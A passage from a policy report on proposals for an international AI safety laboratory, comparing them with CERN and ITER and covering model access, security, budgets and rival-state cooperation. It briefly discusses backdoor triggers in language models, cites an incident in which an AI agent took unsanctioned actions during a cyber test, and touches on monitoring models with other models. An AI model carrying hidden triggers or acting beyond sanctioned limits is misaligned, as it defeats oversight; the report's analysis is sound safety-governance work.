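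Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, by contrast, mainly considers a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. It tentatively prefers an international project to the other feasible options, but worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and too much power in one place. It suggests modelling the project on Intelsat, the American-led organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites, and sharing the benefits widely with non-members. Giving the United States a special role would make the project easier for it to accept, but less reassuring to countries that fear American control.

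### Outlawing the others

MAGIC would be a single facility whose members would sign a treaty banning everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of compute. The United States and China might lead the first group of members, with a credible promise that all other countries could join. Members would jointly support the facility and share its benefits.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 10²⁵, so the ban would begin at about a tenth of that. Cloud companies would enforce it by refusing larger jobs, which they could do easily because they already record how much computing their customers use. Member states would check on one another, keep a register of advanced chips, and restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did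 not join.

Researchers at the facility would begin with models at the level of GPT-4 and try to produce something equally capable and provably safe. If they succeeded, they would move on to slightly more capable systems. If they could not prove safety, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Members would first benefit from narrow systems for science and medicine, before the facility attempted anything more general.

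The computers would not be connected to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments and undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They could go to prison for revealing secrets and could not take similar jobs after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location, perhaps Singapore.

A monopoly removes the competitor problem and the danger of falling behind, but only while the ban holds. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that better algorithms will let people do more with less compute, so the limit would have to keep falling. Eventually it would cover computers that many ordinary businesses own, and enforcing it through a few cloud companies would stop working. Developers have also published the weights of models that exceed the proposed limit, and a treaty signed now could not recall those copies.

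The proposal does not address whether governments would accept a ban or what laws they would need. It acknowledges that a single secretive centre could slow safety research, because several groups would try more ideas than one. One remedy would be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although more sites would be harder to secure. Countries will also want a real share in the work in return for giving up their own, but security requires keeping most of their scientists away from the most advanced models. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the ban but only a few take part in that research. The rest would have to trust a facility they could not fully inspect.

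Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, has since emphasized prohibition. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Governments could agree to such a ban without creating a shared laboratory, which would leave them one fewer institution to negotiate.

### Containment borrowed from biology

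In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) assume that countries have become willing to cooperate ambitiously. They compare a shared laboratory with an "AGI Manhattan Project" in a single country. For ways to run the shared laboratory and make decisions, they look to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the sealed facilities where scientists handle the most dangerous viruses, such as Ebola. In these facilities, air flows inwards, staff wear suits with their own air supply, and a committee reviews experiments before they begin.

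The paper, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, covers how the laboratory should protect the details of its research, prevent leaks, and respond if it discovers a threat to global security. The European and MAGIC plans cover this in much less detail. If a laboratory found, for instance, that a new training method reliably produced dangerous models, it would have to decide whom to tell, knowing that a warning might also help others build such models.

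An earlier paper from the same think tank, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, explains where such a laboratory might fit in international law. It would allow very high-risk AI development only inside an international joint laboratory. This is close to MAGIC's monopoly, but the restriction depends on risk, so governments would need an agreed way to judge how risky a model is before anyone has built it.

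The comparison with biology is useful for designing procedures. An AI laboratory could require approval before each large training run, keep its computers off outside networks and rehearse what to do if a model got out. The comparison is less useful for estimating costs, because a laboratory that trained frontier models would still need chips on the scale of the European plan. Theft is also a bigger problem than in biology, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, and the copy may be worth billions to a company or an army.

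Biologists have also argued about whether to create a danger in order to study it. In 2011 two research groups altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, but critics said the experiments had created the danger they were supposed to warn about. The United States stopped funding the riskiest work of this kind in 2014 and allowed it again in 2017, with case-by-case review. High-containment laboratories had existed for decades, but following their safety rules did not settle whether the knowledge was worth the risk of making the virus. An international AI laboratory would need someone with the authority to decide whether each experiment is worth the risk before it begins, and to refuse permission if it is not.

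## What does the record of CERN and ITER show?

Most plans for an international AI laboratory borrow something from CERN, and a few also cite ITER. Both are scientific collaborations built around enormous machines, but their members fund them differently. ITER has also had much more trouble with costs and delays, so it matters which one an AI project copies.

### How CERN works

CERN's physicists collide beams of particles and study what comes out. Their largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), runs through a 27-kilometre circular tunnel under the French-Swiss border. Twelve European states signed the founding convention in 1953. CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25 members, the newest being Slovenia, which joined in 2025. Yugoslavia withdrew in 1961 and Spain in 1969, though Spain rejoined in 1983.

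A Council governs CERN. CERN's *Our Governance* says that each member state sends two delegates, one representing its government and one its scientists, but has only one vote. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a simple majority settles most questions. A major new research programme needs the approval of two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new member needs the approval of all of them. A country that owes more than two years' contributions normally loses its vote. Staff may not take instructions from any government. In practice, the Council tries to get as close to unanimity as possible.

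Each member's share of the budget depends on its average national income over three recent years. On CERN's scale for 2026, Germany pays 20.4 per cent, or about 252 million Swiss francs, and Estonia pays 0.17 per cent, or about 2 million. Germany, Britain, France and Italy together pay 58 per cent of the budget and have 4 of the 25 votes. The largest contributors have some protection in the Finance Committee, which advises the Council. To recommend the latest annual report, for instance, the committee needed a majority of members that together paid at least 51 per cent of contributions. An AI laboratory could adopt the same rules, but a country that expected to supply most of the money and the models might refuse to join.

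CERN had an income of 1,438 million francs in 2025, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). The staff figures in that report add up to about 2,680 full-time posts. The European AI laboratory proposed by the Centre for Future Generations would employ slightly more people, 3,000, and spend about seven times as much a year, mostly because of the cost of chips.

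Most of the scientists who use CERN work for other institutions. Groups from universities and institutes propose an experiment, and committees of scientists judge it on its merits. If CERN accepts the proposal, it provides the particle beams, and the groups' own funding agencies help pay to build and run the detectors. More than 600 institutes take part, according to CERN's *member states*, and they do not have to be in member countries. CERN (2024) counted 2,101 users from American institutes and 472 from Chinese ones, although neither country is a member. The United States also agreed in 1997 to contribute $531 million to the LHC. A country can therefore be deeply involved in CERN's research without having a vote, which might suit an AI project whose founders could not agree on admitting the United States or China.

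### How ITER works

ITER will be a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold hydrogen so hot that its nuclei fuse and release energy. It is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. ITER will not generate electricity, but its members hope to learn enough from it to design power plants that do.

ITER began as Cold War diplomacy when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a joint fusion programme to President Ronald Reagan at their Geneva summit in November 1985. Fusion was a convenient choice because scientists from East and West had shared their results since the late 1950s, and a tokamak contains no uranium or plutonium usable in a bomb. The Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and Europe began designing the reactor in 1988. The United States left in the late 1990s and returned in 2003. China, South Korea and India also joined, and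 the seven partners signed the ITER agreement in Paris in November 2006, 21 years after the summit.

ITER's *FAQs* say that Europe is responsible for about 45.5 per cent of construction costs, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States for about 9.1 per cent each. Members deliver 90 per cent of their contributions in kind, as finished components and buildings. Each has a national agency that orders its parts, usually from domestic companies. About 140 contracts between ITER and these agencies specify what each member makes.

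ITER values every component in an artificial currency, the ITER Unit of Account, because a magnet may cost more to make in one country than in another. A member that completes a component receives the agreed number of units, whatever it spent. The system divides the work fairly, but it means nobody can give a single reliable figure for what ITER costs.

Every ITER member gets all of the scientific results, even if it pays for only 9.1 per cent of construction. Members must also license inventions made for the project to one another, free of charge, for publicly funded fusion research. These generous terms help to explain why governments put up with the delays.

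### ITER's delays and rising costs

ITER's managers have revised its schedule and cost several times. In the table, "full fuel" means deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen that ITER needs to reach its power goal.

| Plan | Start of operation | Full fuel | Construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 design, 2006 agreement | 2016 | – | €5 billion |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | about €13 billion |
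| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | €4 billion more |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | about €5 billion more |

The last three rows add up to roughly €22 billion, more than four times the 2001 estimate. This total is rough because the figures use different years' prices and the €13 billion is calculated as if European factories made everything. The figure for the latest increase comes from the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, which puts the total delay at about 18 years.

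ITER's delay is smaller than the change from 2025 to 2034 suggests, because the two dates mark different stages. Under the 2016 plan, operators would have run a brief low-energy test in 2025 and then spent years installing more equipment. Under the 2024 plan, they will install much of that equipment first and begin research in 2034 with a more complete machine. The date for full fuel has moved by only four years, from 2035 to 2039.

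Some of the causes would affect any large building project. ITER explains that the 2001 estimate left out some labour costs, inflation and a reserve for unexpected costs. Steel prices then doubled and concrete prices tripled. A design review in 2008 added new magnet coils because the science had advanced. Later, the pandemic closed factories, and the French nuclear regulator was slow with licensing.

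Other causes have more to do with international collaboration. The growth from four members to seven created many more places where one country's component had to fit another's, and ITER lists this among the main reasons for the higher cost. In 2013 outside assessors hired by ITER's Council recommended less bureaucracy, fewer senior managers and a new director-general. The US Department of Energy told Congress in 2016 that ITER's management had "improved substantially".

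ITER's most recent setback shows how one bad part can halt the whole project. Sözcü reports that in late 2021 engineers found a leak in the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the very cold magnets. Cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep in the cooling pipes had caused the leak. ITER decided to replace all 23 kilometres of pipe, and workers had to lift a segment weighing more than 1,000 tonnes back out of the reactor pit.

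ITER's managers knew that dividing the manufacturing among members would complicate the project. They accepted this because each member wanted its own companies to learn how to build fusion reactors, and they say they would have organised the project differently if construction had been the only goal. An AI safety laboratory has no comparable reason to ask each member for a different piece of a computer. It would do better to collect money, as CERN does, and buy what it needs. Even CERN has trouble when it relies on partners for parts. Japanese magnets and American components for the current LHC upgrade are late, and the wait for the American components is delaying assembly in Canada.

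Assembly at ITER has recently gone well. By July 2026 workers had installed six of the nine segments of the reactor chamber, almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The seventh followed in November, and the last two should be in place by the middle of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The 2024 schedule may therefore hold, but it is only two years old and the reactor is not due to start for another eight years.

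### What happened with Russia after 2022

Within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the CERN Council suspended Russia's status as a non-voting observer. It also suspended the observer status of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international centre in Dubna, near Moscow. The Council let CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024, but CERN still counted 305 users from JINR that December. The other members have been paying Ukraine's share of the budget, about 1 million francs in 2025.

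Russia is still a full member of ITER. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes this as a dilemma for the EU, which has imposed sanctions on Russia but relies on Russian expertise and technology for its main fusion project. An Armenian version of the report, mitk.am's *Ինչու է Մոսկվան դեռևս դեր ունի Եվրոպայի ITER միաձուլման նախագծում* (2026), adds that ITER's rules do not allow members to expel another member. Russia supplies one of the large ring-shaped magnets that control the hot gas, devices that heat the gas, and equipment that protects the magnets. The magnet left St Petersburg by ship in November 2022, nine months into the war in Ukraine.

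Britain has left ITER, although it is on good terms with most of the members. It had belonged through the EU's nuclear energy community, and after Brexit it decided in 2023 to pursue its own fusion strategy. ITER has generally stopped hiring British citizens.

These cases suggest that a joint project can survive when one member starts a war and others sanction that member, provided that the rules protect membership and the partners cannot easily replace one another. ITER met both conditions, while CERN could manage without Russia. ITER's in-kind system slowed the project but also helped keep its members together.

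An AI safety laboratory would probably be more like CERN in this respect, because its members would mostly contribute money, staff and chips, and other members could make up for a missing share. Access to frontier models is the exception. If American companies supplied nearly all of them, the United States could seriously damage the laboratory by leaving, and no other member would have that power. ITER is also weak evidence that rivals would share AI research, since Russian engineers can work on a fusion magnet without learning much that would help an army.

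### How similar is AI safety research?

CERN and ITER each exist to share a machine that no member could easily build alone. Much AI safety research doesn't need one, and even experiments that take a lot of computing can usually run in any suitable data centre. CERN concentrates its accelerators near Geneva but spreads its computing across more than 170 centres in 42 countries. An AI safety project could similarly pay for computing time in several places. The argument for one big site is much stronger for a project that trains frontier models, because training them takes tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them.

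CERN and ITER have also benefited from working on questions that stay the same. Peter Higgs and other theorists predicted a new particle in 1964, and physicists at the LHC found it in 2012. ITER still has the power goal set in its 2001 design. Both organisations could therefore spend decades on a machine and be fairly confident that people would still want the answer.

A new kind of AI model can make a safety test obsolete within a year. The Singapore Consensus published its first list of research priorities in 2025 and a new one in 2026. A treaty that fixed the research programme in detail would soon be out of date. CERN's convention specifies the energies of particular accelerators, but it is a useful model because it also lets the Council add programmes by a two-thirds vote. Apart from a basic programme, members choose which programmes to join and pay for.

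The comparison is weakest on commercial rivalry. No company sells particle collisions, and CERN made only about 4 million francs from transferring its technology in 2025, less than 0.3 per cent of its income. Fusion has become more competitive, and ITER now counts at least 43 private fusion ventures with more than $7 billion in investment. But most of them appeared long after ITER's members had agreed to share their results. An AI safety project would need cooperation from companies that are already competing for far larger sums.

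Governments also like big science because it brings contracts to their own companies. CERN tracks which members win too few contracts relative to their contributions, and ITER's system of in-kind contributions guarantees work for companies in each member's territory. An AI laboratory would find this hard to offer. In the Centre for Future Generations' plan, the largest expense is chips from Nvidia, an American company. Governments such as Portugal's or Kenya's would have to justify their contributions by the research alone, or by the jobs at a local data centre if the project built one there.

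CERN's convention requires it to make its results generally available and forbids work for military purposes. AI safety researchers could also publish most of their methods, but the rule would need exceptions for dangerous findings and someone to decide when those exceptions apply.

Secrecy would also make it harder to let outsiders in. CERN can welcome thousands of scientists from non-member countries partly because they will be able to read the results anyway. A laboratory that held companies' model weights would have to vet its visitors and bar some of them from certain work. The more secrets it had, the less it could offer the openness to outside scientists that many supporters find most attractive about CERN.

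These projects also take a long time. CERN's Council approved the LHC in 1994, and the first collisions came in 2009. A 2001 review found that the accelerator would cost about 480 million francs more than planned. The opening slipped by two years, and technical faults then delayed it further. CERN now wants to build a successor in a 91-kilometre tunnel. *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026), by the Dutch particle physics institute Nikhef, reports that the Council aims to be ready for a final decision by 2028. A CERN brochure estimates the cost of the new accelerator at around 15 billion francs, more than ten years of the laboratory's current income.

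AI safety research could not wait that long. If a laboratory took 15 years to open, its founders would have designed it for models that nobody used any more.

Supporters can fairly reply with Chatham House's point that a computing centre can grow unit by unit. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had installed 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days. Technicians can replace a failed chip while the others keep running, whereas a cracked pipe at ITER meant removing an installed part of the reactor. A laboratory could also rent computing power and begin work before it had a building. ITER's record is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI laboratory would take to build.

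ITER is a better guide to the politics. Its partners spent about two years arguing over whether to build in France or Japan, and an AI laboratory could face the same kind of dispute even if it bought standard chips. Chatham House notes that the laboratory would also need a reliable supply of specialised chips, which have been scarce. Because AI chips last only a few years, the laboratory would have to keep buying them, so regular contributions like CERN's would suit it better than a single construction budget.

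European governments avoided some of the wait for CERN by signing a shorter agreement in February 1952, more than a year before the convention was ready. It set up a provisional council to plan the laboratory. Countries that wanted an AI project could do the same, and use rented computers while they negotiated the treaty. Even with its early start, CERN did not have a working accelerator until 1957, and those five years are longer than ChatGPT has existed, so renting would save a lot of time.

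## Could the project get the models, computing power and people it needs?

An international laboratory could open quickly by renting computers, but its staff would also need models to study. With funding, it could get computing power and, within limits, hire people, but it couldn't get access to a model if the company that owns the model, or that company's government, refused.

### How much researchers need to see

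For some experiments, researchers need only the access any customer has, which lets them send requests and read the answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls this black-box access. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave each possible next word. It may also let them fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. White-box access covers everything, including the weights.

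The deception test described earlier would work with black-box access, but a test of unlearning needs more because it involves retraining the model. Researchers can still do this without a copy of the model by uploading their training examples and having the company run the training on its own machines. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that a company can similarly let outsiders query a base model, the version before developers train it to be helpful and cautious, through an API without releasing the weights.

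Ordinary customer access has drawbacks even for tests that need only the model's answers. Released products come with filters, so a tester who asks for help with a cyberattack may measure the filter instead of the model. Companies also cap the number of requests, which can leave a test too small to produce statistically meaningful results. Serious testers therefore want an unfiltered version and a higher cap, preferably before release.

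Queries are also a poor way to find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible sequences. A tester who tried a million a day would need about 340,000 years to try them all. Researchers who can look inside the model can at least search there too.

*Beyond Release* (2025) notes that studying a model's internals often requires access to its weights. This research doesn't necessarily require the newest models, so an international laboratory could begin a good deal of interpretability work on downloadable models without asking anyone's permission.

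Older closed models would be useful too. Researchers can compare several sizes and generations of one model family to see whether a fault gets worse as models grow, but companies often withdraw old models when new ones come out. The laboratory could start by asking companies to deposit their retired models, which would be an easy request because those contain fewer commercial secrets.

A government cannot learn whether a model that a company plans to release next month is dangerous unless testers have access to that model. A sensible laboratory would develop its methods on open and retired models, then apply them to the newest ones through queries and fine-tuning.

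### Copying and theft

Ho and colleagues mention that a researcher might copy the weights of a company's model, or collect enough of its answers to train an imitation. Someone who worked closely with the model might also learn how the company designed and trained it, and take that knowledge to a competitor. Any of these could cost the company money and spread a dangerous capability.

Structured access works best against the first danger. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, which lets outsiders run any process they like on a model without copying its weights. For example, researchers could write a program that records what happens inside the model when it lies, and the company could run the program in its own data centre and return the measurements. A limit on outgoing data would slow theft. If the weights took up a terabyte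 and no more than a gigabyte could leave each day, a thief would need at least 1,000 days to copy them.

That kind of limit does little to stop imitation, because a model's answers are small files. Companies can cap the number of answers instead, but that brings back the problem of tests that are too small. The two sides could probably agree on a cap, since training a good imitation usually takes far more answers than a single test does.

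Keeping information within small teams would help protect design secrets, and so would restricting membership, which Ho and colleagues also suggest. Both measures have scientific drawbacks. A team that hasn't seen the details can't easily check a surprising result, and *Beyond Release* warns that choosing outsiders by their field of expertise may exclude people whose contribution nobody foresaw.

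Nobody has good figures for how much these measures reduce the risk. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed the effect of different kinds of access on theft and misuse as an unanswered research question. A company deciding whether to join would have to rely largely on its own judgment of the laboratory's security.

That opinion would have to cover the laboratory's own computers, because a model under test can also cause security problems. Britain's AI Security Institute has published an incident report about an AI agent that took unsanctioned actions during one of the institute's routine cyber tests. In October 2026 the institute described recent security changes to its testing and the work that remained. A new laboratory should expect hard questions about its security, since even an established institute with close ties to the companies still had work to do.

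### What public testers have been allowed to see

In practice, companies decide how much access outsiders get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that outside testers often got only black-box access. It cites pre-release tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as examples of deeper access. Access to models' internals, training data and companies' own test results was still "highly limited". Academics can get help with ordinary access through schemes such as OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, listed in *After the Award* (2026), so an international laboratory would add little by offering the same kind of help.

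Deeper access can disappear quickly. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the British institute, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute had never before missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model.

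On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched three more models. ITPro, citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked both companies to withhold them from the British until American authorities had tested them. A US official told Politico this was the policy for every new frontier model. The policy can't have denied the British early access every time, because the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

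The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the decision, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that access had been restored. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan, asked whether it would last, told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". By then the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Such tests are done under voluntary agreements with the companies, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

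The British institute's large budget and expert staff did not get it access to Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations saw. Mint's *AI oversight* calls the institute the best-funded agency of its kind in the world and puts the budget of its American equivalent at just $10 million a year. Better computer security would not have helped either, because a political decision in Washington blocked access in September.

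An international laboratory would be more exposed to such decisions than a close ally's institute. NDTV Profit also reports that the US government blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. Most of an international laboratory's staff would not be US nationals. The best protection would be a founding agreement, signed by the United States, that guaranteed access to models on stated terms. Without one, the laboratory should plan research that could continue on open and retired models if it lost access to the newest ones.

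### What the money would buy

The sums below are in different currencies, so the comparisons use rounded exchange rates of $1.25 to the Swiss franc, $1.15 to the euro and $1.30 to the pound.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The table compares three public budgets with that figure. It uses a price of €122,500 per installed chip, including networking and buildings, derived from the Centre for Future Generations plan's figure of €24.5 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips.

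| Yearly budget | In dollars | Days of Anthropic's compute spending | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, £66 million | $86 million | less than 2 | about 600 superchips and nothing else |
| CERN members' contributions for 2026, 1,232 million francs | $1.5 billion | 31 | about 11,000 superchips and nothing else |
| Proposed European laboratory, €10.5 billion | $12.1 billion | 244 | over three years, 200,000 superchips and 3,000 staff |

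The first row understates the British institute's computing power, because it also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities.

With a CERN-sized budget, the laboratory could train a model of GPT-4's class for a safety experiment, change something and train it again, but it could not keep up with the companies' newest models. Each superchip contains two AI chips, so 11,000 superchips would make a cluster of 22,000 chips. The Centre estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the equivalent of 2,000 to 5,000 such chips.

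Anthropic's accounts suggest that the Centre's cost estimate for a laboratory that could compete in 2026 was about right. Excluding staff costs, the plan comes to €27 billion over three years, or roughly $10 billion a year. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in six months, a rate of about $12 billion a year. But that was almost five times what it spent in the same months of 2025. If spending keeps growing at close to that pace, a three-year budget will be out of date before the laboratory is finished.

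Other companies are spending even more. In 2026, OpenAI is on track to spend $45 billion more than it takes in, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). That is about 29 times what CERN's members contribute each year. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that the company plans to spend $856 billion on computing from 2026 to 2030. That averages $171 billion a year, 14 times the European plan's yearly cost.

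Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make a combined $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At about $2 billion a day, they spend the equivalent of CERN members' yearly contributions in about 18 hours. Not all of this goes on AI, and much of the computing power will serve customers. Even so, governments that wanted the project to build frontier models would face a cost of competing that rises every year.

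A laboratory that only studied models could stay out of that contest, but its computing costs would rise too. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports a July 2026 warning from the British institute that cheap tests may understate what a model can do to computer systems, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". The reason is partly statistical. If a model succeeds at a difficult hack once in every 100 attempts, a test of 10 attempts has only a 10 per cent chance of recording a success (1 − 0.99¹⁰). With 300 attempts, which a patient attacker would make, the chance is 95 per cent, but the test costs 30 times as much. The institute has released a tool called optstop that saves some of this money by ending a test once its estimates are precise enough.

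Companies could also cover part of the cost in kind. Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have promised £200 million in credits for using their models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. An international laboratory might get similar offers. Credits cost a company little to give and would cover the large tests the institute has in mind. But they don't provide access to the models' weights, and a laboratory that received two-thirds of its resources from the companies it studied would have trouble persuading people that it was independent.

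### Taking researchers away from the companies

A well-funded laboratory might do harm by hiring safety researchers away from AI companies. Ho and colleagues worry that safety research may go best close to where developers build the models, because researchers there understand the systems better. The companies also need in-house experts who can object when something looks unsafe. Chatham House adds that outsiders learn of problems late, since even a company that publishes its safety concerns takes time to do so.

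This worry is reasonable, and it applies most to the few people who could stop or change a product. If a company's best safety engineer left for Geneva, the company might release its next model with a fault that the engineer would have caught. Losing a researcher who spent most of the week on long-term theory would do much less harm. The laboratory could also recruit from universities and neighbouring fields, which would increase the total number of safety researchers.

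Ho and colleagues propose dual appointments or advisory roles, so company researchers could work for the project without leaving their jobs. They also expect the problem to shrink if safety becomes a separate profession with its own practices, like auditing. Dual appointments would keep information flowing, but they are hard to combine with the security measures above. An Anthropic employee who spent two days a week at the laboratory could not examine OpenAI's unreleased model. These researchers would have to work on open models or their own employer's, and someone else would have to judge the results.

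Public institutes can recruit people from the leading companies. The British institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The Centre for Future Generations thinks well-known scientists like these attract others, so it would start its own laboratory by hiring some.

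The institute did have to supplement civil service pay. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an advertisement for a job there, offers £145,000 at the top level, of which £68,770 is ordinary salary and the rest is a "technical talent allowance". At the rates above, £145,000 is about €164,000, a third of what the European plan allows for an average employee, though the plan's figure is the full cost of employing someone, so the difference in pay is smaller. The Centre mentions AI companies offering top researchers millions of dollars in shares. Some people evidently accept much less to work on safety in government, but nobody knows how many more would.

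An international laboratory could afford better salaries. Employing 300 researchers at €500,000 each would cost €150 million a year, about a ninth of CERN members' contributions. The difficulty would be political, because ministers would have to defend paying researchers several times what ministers themselves earn. Founders could avoid repeating that argument every year by writing a separate pay scale into the founding agreement.

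Researchers care about more than pay. The Centre argues that many academics moved to companies to test ideas on more computers than a university could give them. Chatham House warns that a public body may look less attractive if its staff are always behind on the most capable systems. Losing access to models would therefore damage recruitment as well as research.

Security clearance could cause more trouble than salaries. Britain's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. But for roles that need vetting, it says the lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain and the highest usually requires ten. A laboratory with staff from 30 countries couldn't use a rule like that. Each member government would have to vet its own citizens, and the companies would have to trust all of those checks.

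### When AI does some of the research

AI agents can now write the code for an experiment, run the trials and sort through the results, so a laboratory can replace some engineering time with computing time. In the European plan, one employee costs €500,000 a year, about the same as four installed superchips, which should last around four years. Leaving aside electricity, the laboratory should buy the chips if agents running on them would do more useful work over four years than one extra person would do in one year.

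Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). It uses some of its compute to run Claude for its own staff. The company did not disclose its spending on safety research, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Filing* notes, so it is unknown how much of the total supports safety.

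Automation weakens the objection that the project would divert researchers from the companies, because a laboratory with good AI agents would need fewer of them. It would still need experienced scientists to choose the questions and to notice when an agent's report looked sound but was wrong, and these are the people the companies would least like to lose.

But it makes model access more important. The best research assistant is usually a frontier model, and company researchers can use a new one before its release. A public laboratory that had to wait would test the model later and also do slower research. The laboratory would also pay the companies for much of its labour. It would need to choose carefully which model checks which, because an agent built on Claude should not be the only check on whether Claude is honest. The laboratory could have a rival company's model repeat the analysis,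 or run an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody outside could switch it off.

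## Can rival states do AI safety research together?

In September 2026 the White House temporarily withheld new American models even from Britain's safety institute, so it is unlikely to share them with a laboratory that employs Chinese scientists. But much safety research doesn't need those models, and rivals have shared sensitive science before, as members of the ITER fusion project still do. Whether the United States and China could work together on a particular safety problem depends largely on whether the research would also help a rival build stronger or more harmful systems.

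### How safety research can help a rival

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like those. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI do what people want. It also turned programs that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions, which made them far more useful and easier to sell. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives it as an example of a "capability externality", a gain in performance that comes with a gain in safety.

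Testing can have the same effect. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers look for ways to make it perform as well as possible on dangerous tasks. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A tester who shared a similar trick for cyberattacks would help the other side carry out more effective attacks. Even a test score is useful to someone building a dangerous system, because it shows whether the latest version is an improvement.

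*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a similar warning about scalable oversight, which means using weaker AI systems, often with human help, to supervise stronger ones. A developer with good methods for this might feel free to build systems that people could no longer monitor on their own.

Whether a country should mind helping its rival in this way depends on what it fears most. Someone who expects a war with China might prefer Chinese military AI to be unreliable, while someone who expects an accident would want it to work properly. The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries gained from avoiding an accidental war, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe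 without revealing secrets about the weapons. Few AI safety methods are as easy to separate from the technology they protect.

### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks for a government considering joint research with a rival. The research could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones. It could also help the rival catch up. Joint work could expose secrets about other technology, since studying how AI might attack a country's networks requires learning how those networks are built. Finally, a partner with bad intentions might use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

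The paper then considers how far these risks apply to verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. It concludes that verification and protocols suit rivals best, though it doesn't rule out the other two. It compares risks and leaves benefits for later work, so a low-risk subject isn't necessarily worth funding. None of its 22 authors worked at a Chinese institution, so it gives a Western view of what both sides might accept.

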